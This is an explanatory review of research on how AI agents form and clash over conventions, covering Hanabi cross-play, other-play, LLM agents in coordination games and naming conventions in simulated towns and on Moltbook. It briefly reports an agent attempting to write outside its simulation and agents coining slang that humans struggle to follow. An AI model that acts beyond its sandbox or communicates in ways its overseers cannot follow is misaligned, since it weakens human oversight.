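Developers often train agents together and test them with the same partners, which is known as self-play. If one group of drivers learned to keep left and another learned to keep right, both would get a perfect score on this test, and neither score would show that the other group does the opposite.

Cross-play pairs agents from separate training runs, which have never met. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define the score for two training runs, A and B, as the average over both ways of assigning the roles:

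cross-play = ½ × (score with A as player 1 and B as player 2 + score with B as player 1 and A as player 2)

A large gap between self-play and cross-play means the agents rely on arbitrary conventions from their own training. The left-hand and right-hand drivers score 1 in self-play and 0 in cross-play. If a developer trained many groups and half of them settled on each side, the average cross-play score would be about 0.5, even though each pairing of groups either always works or never does. Wolski and colleagues found that real cross-play scores also tend to cluster, so a test with only a few training runs can be misleading.

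### Good scores with the wrong partner

Much of the evidence comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. Together they try to play the cards in each of five colors in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. They can give a limited number of hints about the color or number of a partner's cards, and three mistakes end the game. A hint can carry extra meaning if both players know the same convention for interpreting it.

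Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, used a leading method of the time to train 12 agents to play a card game. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their training partners and 2.52 when paired with one another. In one case, an agent hinted a certain color to mean "discard your first card", but an agent from another training run took the hint to mean "play your second card".

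### Training across symmetries

Hu and colleagues propose a remedy called other-play, which prevents agents from relying on interchangeable labels. They illustrate it with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and earn a reward only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine because it is worth more. But a stranger trained in another pair has probably settled on a different one, so the expected reward when the two meet is 1/9, or about 0.11.

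In other-play, each agent sees the nine equivalent levers in its own random order, which changes every episode. An agent that always pulls "lever 3" therefore matches its partner only one time in nine, even during training. Both agents learn to pull the 0.9 lever because it is the only one they can both identify, and agents in other training runs learn to do the same.

In Hanabi, the colors are interchangeable, like the levers. *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) notes that the five colors can be rearranged in 120 ways without changing the game. When one agent hints red, its partner may see a blue hint, so a secret meaning for red is useless, but a hint that only points out a card still works.

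| Training method | Score with training partner | Score with agents from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Leading method | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With a card-prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The extra task was to predict whether a card was playable or safe to discard, which encouraged agents to rely on what they knew about the cards. It helped more than other-play did by itself, so the score of 22.07 isn't due to other-play alone.

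### Where other-play fails

Other-play can avoid an arbitrary choice only if there is a non-arbitrary option, like the 0.9 lever, and drivers have none. If left and right are completely interchangeable, an agent in other-play matches its partner half the time whatever it does, so the two groups of drivers would still need some way to pick a side.

Some secret codes also still work after the colors are relabeled. For example, one of Hu and colleagues' agents used a hint of *any* color to mean "play your fifth card". Both agents also have to use the method, because an agent that pulls the 0.9 lever gets nothing if its partner pulls a 1-point lever.

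A designer also has to know the game's symmetries beforehand. Cui, Hu and colleagues point out in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) that finding them is computationally hard. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes a way to learn approximate symmetries, including some that aren't simple relabelings.

### More randomness during training

A simpler method has since done better than other-play in Hanabi. Training often includes a small bonus for keeping an agent's choices random, so that it keeps exploring. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) made this bonus much larger, then had each trained agent always take its most probable action.

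They explain the idea with a small game in which both players receive the same payoff:

| | Partner picks A | Partner picks B | Partner picks C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent picks A** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Agent picks B** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Agent picks C** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Two agents that train together settle on both choosing A or both choosing B, and each gets 2. If an agent that learned A meets one that learned B, each gets −2. C earns 1 whatever the partner chooses. When the partner's choices are still close to random, A and B each earn only about 1/3 on average, so agents that train with a lot of randomness learn to choose C.

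In Hanabi, Forkel and colleagues compared a bonus of 0.01 with one of 0.05 (0.08 for five players):

| Players | Small bonus, self-play | Small bonus, cross-play | Large bonus, self-play | Large bonus, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

With the small bonus, cross-play got much worse as the number of players rose from two to four. Each player comes from a different training run, so adding players adds conventions that can clash. The large bonus removed almost all of the gap, except with five players.

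The method fails when the safe option depends on a reliable partner. In a game called Cat and Dog, Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob, behind a wall, has to guess which it is. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal with a light, but nothing determines whether "on" means cat or dog. She can also show Bob the animal for a deduction of points, or end the game and earn 1 point. When the deduction was 3 points, Forkel and colleagues' agents learned to show the animal and earned 7. When it was 8, they could still have earned 2 that way, but with high randomness Alice learned to end the game instead, because Bob might guess wrong even after seeing the animal. In Yokai, another cooperative game, the gap closed only once the agents' choices were so random that they hardly learned to play.

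These tests mostly compare runs of the same program, but real developers write their own programs. Wolski and colleagues made 22 versions of an other-play program for Yokai and kept the 11 that learned to play well. Agents scored an average of 4.89 with agents from other runs of the same version and 4.85 with agents from different versions, so small differences in the code didn't matter, at least in this game.

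### "Natural" conventions in language models

Language-model agents can have incompatible conventions without having trained together. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) had them play Cat and Dog with a 5-point penalty for removing the wall, so the safe choice earned 5 points. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro turned on the light to mean "cat", but GPT-5.2 reasoned that the natural meaning was "dog" and guessed wrong. Pairs of different models scored well below 5.

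Even copies of the same model could disagree. When told that its partner was an identical copy, GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 5% of games instead of about 75%, apparently expecting the copy to understand its signal. But the models did not consistently treat the same signal as natural, and coordination got worse. Greater ability didn't reliably help either. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often when they reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

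Words give these agents a shared background, which other-play removes. In one small card game, programs written by different models coordinated almost perfectly because they all matched cards to actions in alphabetical order. Rules that each look safe can still clash. In Cat and Dog, some programs paired "cat" with "on", while others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1 and paired "cat" with "off". Alphabetical order would also reverse if one agent read the rules in German, where *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

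Hayler and colleagues then gave both agents the same written principle of avoiding any signal or role assignment that they could swap for an equivalent one. The table shows average scores for pairs of the same model. The repeated game has ten rounds and a maximum score of 100.

| Game | Model | Without the principle | With the principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.75 | 5.00 |
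| Cat and Dog | GPT-5.2 | 4.50 | 5.00 |
| Repeated version | Grok 4.1 Fast | 95.80 | 50.00 |
| Repeated version | GPT-5.2 | 82.71 | 50.00 |

The principle worked in the single game, including between different models. In the repeated game, it roughly halved Grok's score. The agents had time to agree on a code but played safe in every round. In another task, two agents had to cross a fragile bridge one at a time, and the principle led some pairs to wait for each other indefinitely. They had to make an arbitrary choice about who would cross first, much as drivers must settle on a side of the road, and the principle discouraged such choices.

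### Pairing trained agents with people

People bring their own conventions when they work with agents. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) studied this in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, using a simple version of the video game Overcooked in which two cooks put onions in a pot and deliver the soup. Some agents trained only with other agents, while others trained with a model of human play based on about 16 recorded games per kitchen.

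Sixty people then played with one type of agent each, in five kitchens. The agents that had trained with the human model did better in three kitchens and about as well as the best of the others in two. Agents trained by self-play had rigid habits. In one kitchen they used only the top pot, and waited beside it while their human partner filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they walked in one direction and kept bumping into people going the other way until the people yielded.

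The differences were smaller than in tests with simulated people, probably because real people learned to work around the agents. When the human partner does all the adapting, an agent's inflexibility can go unnoticed.

Hu and colleagues had 20 members of a board game club play Hanabi once with each of two bots. The players averaged 15.75 points with an other-play bot and 9.15 with a self-play bot. With the same deck, the other-play bot did better in 15 of 20 comparisons and worse in three. The self-play bot had scored 20.99 with agents from other training runs, so scoring well with other AI agents doesn't guarantee that an agent will play well with people.

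Training with a variety of partners can help, but those partners' preferences have to include the ones people have. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an Overcooked agent that had trained with many partners but still ignored a person who wanted to make tomato soup. The agent added onions, which made the soup worthless. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people tested four agents in the ring-shaped kitchen. Only the agent trained on deliberately different conventions scored above 3.25, the average score with an expert human partner.

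*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) makes such tests easier to repeat by offering simulated Hanabi players built from more than 100,000 human games. It also tests a language-model agent, DeepSeek-R1, alongside older kinds of agents. The results of Carroll and colleagues are a reason to check the findings with real people too.

### Joining a group that already has a convention

An agent that is about to join an existing group doesn't have to avoid arbitrary conventions if it can find out which ones the group uses. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, add a few observations of the group to ordinary self-play. The agent trains with simulated partners, and all of them try to maximize

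reward in the game + λ × Σ log(probability of the observed action)

The sum covers every observed situation, and λ sets how much the observations count. If the group turned left in some situation, an agent that would turn left there with probability 0.99 loses 0.01 points before multiplying by λ (log 0.99 ≈ −0.01), while an agent that would turn left with probability 0.01 loses 4.6.

A few observations can be enough because self-play teaches the agent how to drive without crashing, so the observations only have to steer it toward one of a few stable conventions. Lerer and Peysakhovich prove, for a certain class of games and a simpler learning rule, that using observed behavior lets training reach the group's convention from more starting points.

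They tested the method in three games:

- **Traffic.** Ten agents drove to destinations on a grid, gaining 1 point for each arrival and losing 5 for hitting another agent. Twenty training runs produced two conventions, left and right. Twenty observations, two from each driver, were enough for a newcomer to learn the right one. An agent that only imitated those observations drove badly.
- **Language.** A speaker used one of 20 symbols to tell a listener which of three landmarks to go to. They could choose among at least 6,840 languages (20 × 19 × 18), so separately trained pairs couldn't communicate. Imitation was enough for new speakers, who only had to learn three symbols. New listeners also had to learn how to move, and needed both observations and self-play.
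- **Hunting.** Two agents could each collect plants for 1 point or catch a stag together for 5 points each. Agents in ordinary self-play always settled on plants, because hunting alone earns nothing. With a moderate number of observations of successful hunters, newcomers often learned to hunt.

The hunting result is the most impressive because the observations led agents to a convention they didn't find by themselves. But the method assumes that the group has already settled on a stable convention and that its members have no reason to mislead newcomers. Carroll and colleagues point out that people may not be playing an equilibrium. The newcomer also has to do its learning before it arrives, and neural networks of this kind can be slow to adapt afterward, as the berry agents were when the mix of players changed between episodes.

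### Different ideas of fairness

Drivers don't care which side they use, but other groups may disagree about which convention is fair. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, use an uneven version of Bach or Stravinsky:

| | Player 2 picks Bach | Player 2 picks Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 picks Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 picks Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

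Bach gives the higher total payoff (5 versus 4), while Stravinsky splits the payoff more equally. If player 1 wants the highest total and player 2 wants equality, they go to different concerts and get nothing. Both standards are reasonable, and neither player is trying to exploit the other.

Stastny and colleagues trained agents on several games, then paired agents from separate runs (cross-play). In the prisoner's dilemma, which has one obvious way to cooperate, these agents usually cooperated. In the uneven games, they did slightly worse with partners that had the same standard and much worse with partners that had a different one.

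One of these games is played on a grid with two kinds of coin. The players can collect a cooperation coin only together, and doing so gives the highest total payoff but benefits one of them more. Each player can also collect a disagreement coin of its own color without the other's help. By an equality standard, the player who benefits less should sometimes collect its disagreement coin. In the next table, a score of 1 is the best possible result by at least one of the two standards, and 0 is a complete failure to cooperate. An adaptable agent accepts either standard.

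| | Other player wants highest total | Other player wants equality | Other player is adaptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One player wants highest total** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **One player wants equality** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **One player is adaptable** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Two agents with different standards scored 0.12 in one arrangement and 0.92 in the other, probably because each agent's standard favored itself in the first and its partner in the second. Making one agent adaptable raised the low score to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent it was.

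Adaptable agents are easy to exploit, however. Suppose that two adaptable players in the concert game settle on Bach half the time and on Stravinsky half the time. Ignoring the time they need to settle, the average payoffs are:

| | Player 2 insists on Stravinsky | Player 2 adapts |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 insists on Bach** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Player 1 adapts** | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

If one player adapts, the other does better by insisting (4 rather than 3 for player 1, and 2 rather than 1.5 for player 2). If both insist, both get nothing. As in the demand game, the player that gives way is left with the convention it likes less. Stastny and colleagues show that this tradeoff is general, because an agent that cooperates well with many standards gives its partners a reason to insist on their own.

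### Do agents punish outsiders for harmless differences?

In the coin game, agents sometimes mistook a different idea of fairness for cheating and punished it. The adaptable agents avoided this by first checking whether the partner's behavior fitted another acceptable standard. This is only indirect evidence about how agents treat harmless differences, because taking a disagreement coin affects the other player's reward, and the designers had programmed the agents to punish defection.

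Agents would probably also punish outsiders for differences that hurt nobody, though this is an inference. The agents that learned norms by watching who got punished judged an act by how often their own group had sanctioned it. If such a group had learned to fire at anyone who planted blue berries, it would presumably fire at a newcomer from a group where blue was normal. The newcomer would have no way to know why, and the group couldn't learn to tolerate blue planting if its classifiers had already been frozen.

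A direct test would pair two groups whose rules differ only in a taboo on a harmless berry. If agents fired more often at outsiders who ate that berry than at outsiders who didn't, they would be punishing the difference in rules itself.

### Merging two populations

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have merged two established populations of language-model agents, but simple theory gives some predictions. Suppose 60 agents that keep left and 40 that keep right mix freely. Keeping left succeeds in about 60% of encounters and keeping right in about 40%, so agents that keep right gain by switching, and the larger group's convention should replace the other. But if agents in each group still have more than half of their encounters within their own group, they do better to keep their own convention, and both conventions can last.

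When two populations of language models meet, a small one that uses the stronger word might convert a larger one that uses the weaker word, because of collective bias.

*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment, which mixed agents with people. It varied the share of language-model agents in groups that played a game of describing things to random partners. Groups with few agents agreed on expressions that came from the people, while groups with many agreed on expressions that came from the agents. Intermediate shares disrupted agreement, as one would expect from two blocs of similar size.

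The agents were influential because they started with similar expressions and rarely changed them. People at first resisted expressions from partners they took to be AI, but gradually adopted them. These groups formed their conventions during the game, so the results don't show what happens when both sides arrive with an established convention.

### Choosing a remedy

Conventions are most likely to fail with outsiders when there is an equally good alternative and no common cue for choosing between them. Secret meanings for color hints are an example. A convention is safer if its payoff makes it stand out, as with the 0.9 lever, or if both sides attach the same meaning to a word.

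The best remedy depends on what the developers know. If they can agree on a training method but not on a convention, the evidence for other-play and for more randomness is good in Hanabi and weaker elsewhere. If the group already has a convention, a few observations of it are more useful because they also help with choices like left or right. If the developers expect human partners, they need data from people, since success with other AI agents is a poor substitute. For language models, a shared written principle can prevent bad guesses when agents meet once, but agents that will meet repeatedly also need permission to build a convention.

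Disagreements about fairness are harder to resolve, because each side may prefer to wait for the other to adapt. Developers could agree on a standard before deployment, but they would first have to settle the same disagreement among themselves.

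## Do shared conventions form among AI agents outside controlled experiments?

In most of the experiments described so far, a researcher chose the agents, decided who could meet and rewarded the agents for matching. By 2026, many agents were also interacting in more open settings, such as simulated towns and social networks, where they could talk about anything and usually gained nothing directly by using the same words. Agents develop shared names and expressions there too, but observers rarely control who joins, so they can't easily tell how the make-up of the population affects the result.

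### Many new names, few shared ones

A shared name lets a group refer to a place, a tool or a plan without describing it each time. Price and Baronchelli (2026), in *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies*, tracked the names that agents coined in 2,557,395 messages from 44,845 agents or accounts. The messages came from eight simulated towns, 40 grid worlds and a public social network. Agents coined many names in every setting, but few became shared.

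To measure how a name spreads, a researcher has to know who used it first, who could have seen it and who used it afterward. Price and Baronchelli found that adoption was correlated with exposure and was highest near whoever coined the name.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why most names would then fail to spread. Suppose 20 agents notice each new user of a name, and each has a 4% chance of adopting it. Each user then recruits 0.8 others on average, so the name ends up with about five users in total. If the chance is 6%, each user recruits 1.2 others on average, and the name can spread widely. But about two thirds of such names still die out early because their first few users happen to recruit too few others.

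In the towns and on the social network, agents adopted shorter names more often. The calculation suggests that even a slight preference for short names could greatly affect which names spread, since names always fade at 4% but may spread widely at 6%. But length may not be the cause, because agents might give short names to things they expect to mention often, and those names would probably spread anyway.

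Names that spread through a whole town within hours mostly referred to tools and proposals, perhaps because many agents needed to discuss them at once. In one town, a burst of naming followed an attempt to write outside the simulation.

### Did the name spread, or did agents invent it twice?

Two agents that use the same new name may never have influenced each other. In *Why AI gives everyone the same name*, Schipper (2026) asked 19 models to name ten projects, in 505 runs. Nine models agreed on names like "Ledgerly". On the code-sharing site GitHub, the number of projects called Ledgerly rose from 10 to 803. If two agents in a simulated town both used that name, an observer might wrongly conclude that one had learned it from the other.

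Price and Baronchelli ran follow-up experiments that help with this problem. They gave agents objects with no distinguishing features, so nothing about an object could suggest its name. The agents still introduced labels, and independent populations settled on different ones, so the models' training can't have fixed the names. This shows that agents can form arbitrary naming conventions, but not that every shared name in the towns or on the social network spread by contact.

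The edit history of a small public wiki gives more direct evidence of copying, because it records what was on each page when an agent wrote there. In June 2026, thousands of AI agents taking a timed test used the wiki to leave notes for one another. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) analyzed the edits of 1,201 usernames. Agents were typically active for about two hours and remembered nothing afterward, so later arrivals could learn the wiki's conventions only from the wiki itself.

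De Marzo and colleagues examined 17 choices between two forms, such as "R4" or "#4" for the fourth round of a test. If a share ρ of the earlier uses on a page have form A, a newcomer writes A with a probability of about

μ_A + (1 − μ_A − μ_B) × ρ

Here μ_A is the chance that an agent writes A when it sees only B, and μ_B is the chance that it writes B when it sees only A. If both are 0.05 and 60% of the uses on a page are "R4", the newcomer writes "R4" 59% of the time.

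The researchers interpret these two numbers as measures of the agent's own habits. For names coined on the wiki, they add up to 0.09 on average, because an agent is unlikely to come up with such a name without seeing it. The sum is 0.23 for near-synonyms such as "deadline" and "horizon", and 0.28 for style choices such as capital letters. A shared style choice is therefore weaker evidence of copying than a shared invented name.

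Usernames followed a similar pattern. If two in ten recent names contained "Scout", about two in ten newcomers put "Scout" in theirs. In a simulation, each newcomer built a name from three pieces, inventing a piece 7% of the time and otherwise copying one from a recent name. This produced 252 distinct pieces, compared with 256 in the real record. Simple copying is enough to explain the overall pattern, although the logs don't record what each agent read.

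According to a September 2026 essay by Baronchelli, agents in a security incident that year also developed shared shorthand and rules for coordinating their work.

### Local expressions in Emergence World

Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) designed Emergence World, a platform for simulated towns, to study behavior that develops over weeks or months, including how agents from different model families influence one another. The agents have roles and memories, earn and spend money, and vote.

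In September 2026, the company Emergence AI published a report that followed eight populations of ten agents each. According to Baronchelli, the agents were not told to invent expressions or rewarded for doing so. In one world, agents called reviewers who had no part in the work under review "cold hands". In another, agents used "the ledger remembers" to warn that anything they did could be held against them later. Other agents picked up these expressions and soon used them without explaining them.

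SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) reports more than 5,000 uses of "the ledger remembers". That count doesn't show how widely the phrase spread, since ten agents could reach 5,000 by using it 500 times each. Baronchelli cautions that the study doesn't show that the agents invented a new language or deliberately hid their meaning. Some messages were merely compressed, while others used metaphors or jargon with no clear meaning.

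The populations differed in which models they contained. According to Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, agents running different companies' models can share a world. Agents developed less slang when different models took part, according to an account of the study from Northeastern University summarized by Downes (2026) in *AI agents are developing odd dialects humans struggle to follow*.

This might be an effect of composition, but the study can't establish that, because each world ran only once. If composition made no difference and only one of the eight worlds were mixed, that world would still have the least slang one time in eight by chance. Small early events can also have large effects in a world that runs for weeks, so two worlds with the same models might develop very different amounts of slang. A proper test would run each combination of models many times and keep everything else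 the same.

A smaller experiment in *KoAGE* (2026), a benchmark about new Korean words, comes closer to such a test. Groups of four agents talked and could settle on a shared name. A session counted as a success if at least two agents reported the same name at the end.

| Models in the group | Sessions with a shared name | Share of those names that were abbreviations |
|---|---|---|
| Four different models | 97% | 42% |
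| GPT-5.6 Sol only | 100% | 42% |
| Gemini 3 Flash only | 100% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 only | 96% | 26% |
| Solar Pro 4 only | 79% | 26% |

Mixing models didn't prevent agreement here, but it affected whose name the group adopted. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3 Flash proposed 25 of the 31 shared names in the mixed groups. Speaking first doesn't explain this, because the agent that proposed the shared name had spoken first in only eight sessions. The result is compatible with the one from Emergence World, since agreeing on one name in a group of four is much easier than developing slang in a town.

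### Do agents become alike, or do similar agents find each other?

Chirper.ai is a social media platform whose users are language-model agents. Hashemi and Macy (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, studied 7 million posts and interactions among 32,000 of these agents over a year. They found that similar agents tended to connect (homophily) and that contact changed what agents did (social influence), as also happens in human social networks.

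It is hard to tell the two apart, because both lead to clusters of agents that talk alike. Suppose half the agents on a platform have prompts that make them poetic and half have prompts that make them technical. In any week, a poetic agent has a 60% chance of using a certain metaphor and a technical agent has a 10% chance, whatever they read. Each agent follows one other, which is of its own kind 80% of the time. An observer who can't see the prompts would find the following:

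| The agent it follows | Chance that an agent uses the metaphor |
|---|---|
| Uses the metaphor | 46% |
| Doesn't use it | 29% |

The metaphor looks contagious, but no agent has influenced another. The followed agent's use of it only hints at what kind of agent its follower is. If the observer could compare poetic agents only with each other, the difference would disappear, because they all have the same 60% chance. On real platforms, the relevant trait may be hidden in a prompt or in a model's training. Checking which agent used the metaphor first doesn't solve the problem either, because some agents may be quicker to take up a style that suits them. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Shalizi and Thomas that observational studies generally can't separate homophily from contagion.

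Li, Han and colleagues studied 3.1 million posts made by about 179,000 agents over 100 days on Moltbook, a Reddit-like site for AI agents. In the 42 forums they analyzed in detail, the average difference between two forums' vocabularies rose by about a third between weeks 5 and 22. One possible explanation is that agents were learning their forum's way of talking.

But agents that stayed a long time didn't become more alike. Newcomers already wrote in a style that suited the forum they joined, and agents whose posts were more typical of the forum stayed active longer. A forum can become more uniform in this way without any agent changing. If six of ten agents use a word and two of the others leave, the share that uses it rises from 60% to 75%.

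The forums' vocabularies would then be explained by which agents joined and which left. By the tests described earlier, such a shared vocabulary may be a regularity rather than a convention, since each agent might write the same way whatever the others did. Following the same agents over time gives good evidence against gradual adaptation, but it doesn't rule out all influence, because an agent could copy a word within a single conversation and drop it afterward.

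Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, likewise found that Moltbook agents hardly adapted to those they interacted with, and that influence didn't last. They attribute the lack of stable agreement to the absence of a shared social memory. The wiki's pages, by contrast, could serve as such a memory, and conventions there passed between agents that were never active at the same time.

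### People behind the accounts

Some apparent agent conventions on a public platform may come from people. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues explain that people can post on Moltbook only through their AI assistants. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) found that humans were behind most of the viral stories of Moltbook agents founding religions or becoming conscious. Agents running on their own tend to post at regular intervals because their software wakes them on a fixed cycle, and human prompting disrupts that rhythm.

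Human posting is a serious problem for claims based on one popular expression, but less of a problem for Price and Baronchelli's main finding, because agents in the towns and grid worlds also coined many names and shared few of them. People also influence the make-up of the population. Li, Han and colleagues point out that Moltbook agents run on various models and have prompts that set their personality and interests. A finance forum and a philosophy forum therefore differ in their members as well as their topics, so an observer can't attribute a difference in language to either one alone.

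### When does a shared expression become a norm?

An agent that calls a reviewer something other than "cold hands" may confuse the others, but it hasn't necessarily done anything forbidden. The phrase "the ledger remembers" warns that others will judge past actions, but even that isn't evidence of a norm unless agents treat offenders worse.

Agents sometimes write rules for one another. In *TerraLingua* (2026), agents in a simulated world left behind texts that others could read and extend, and some of these texts told agents how they should behave. Heyes calls this commentary. It is closer to a norm than a shared name is, but a researcher would still have to check whether agents enforced the rules.

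Votes on Moltbook could be a mild form of enforcement. Li, Han and colleagues found that posts closer in meaning to the rest of their forum tended to get higher scores. The difference was small, with scores about 3% higher for a 0.1 increase in similarity (1 means identical in meaning). Voters may have been rewarding posts for staying on topic rather than punishing an unusual way of speaking.

### Where observation and experiments agree

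Both kinds of evidence suggest that contact shapes conventions locally. In naming games on a ring, neighbors agree on a word while distant regions use others. Similarly, on the wiki, two uses of the same convention were about 19 percentage points more likely to match if they were on the same page. When the page and recent uses elsewhere favored different forms, agents followed the page 72% of the time.

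Populations in laboratory naming games usually agree on a convention, while most names in the towns, in the grid worlds and on the social network never spread. This is to be expected, because laboratory agents usually pick from a short list and gain by matching, whereas agents elsewhere can ignore a new name or describe the thing instead. An experiment without these options will probably overestimate how readily agents form conventions.

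Agents on the wiki may also copy differently from those in naming games. In naming games, many models choose the leading word more often than its share of what they have seen, which helps it win. On the wiki, agents used forms in the proportions they saw. This doesn't favor the leading form on average, but it gives great influence to whoever writes on a page first.

Researchers who observe agents outside experiments can see what the agents choose to name and how often a name fails to catch on, which they can't see in a game with a fixed list of words. But to learn how a population's make-up affects its conventions, someone has to vary that make-up. A platform's operator could randomly assign new agents to similar communities, so that they couldn't seek out agents like themselves, and then check whether each group adopted its own community's words.
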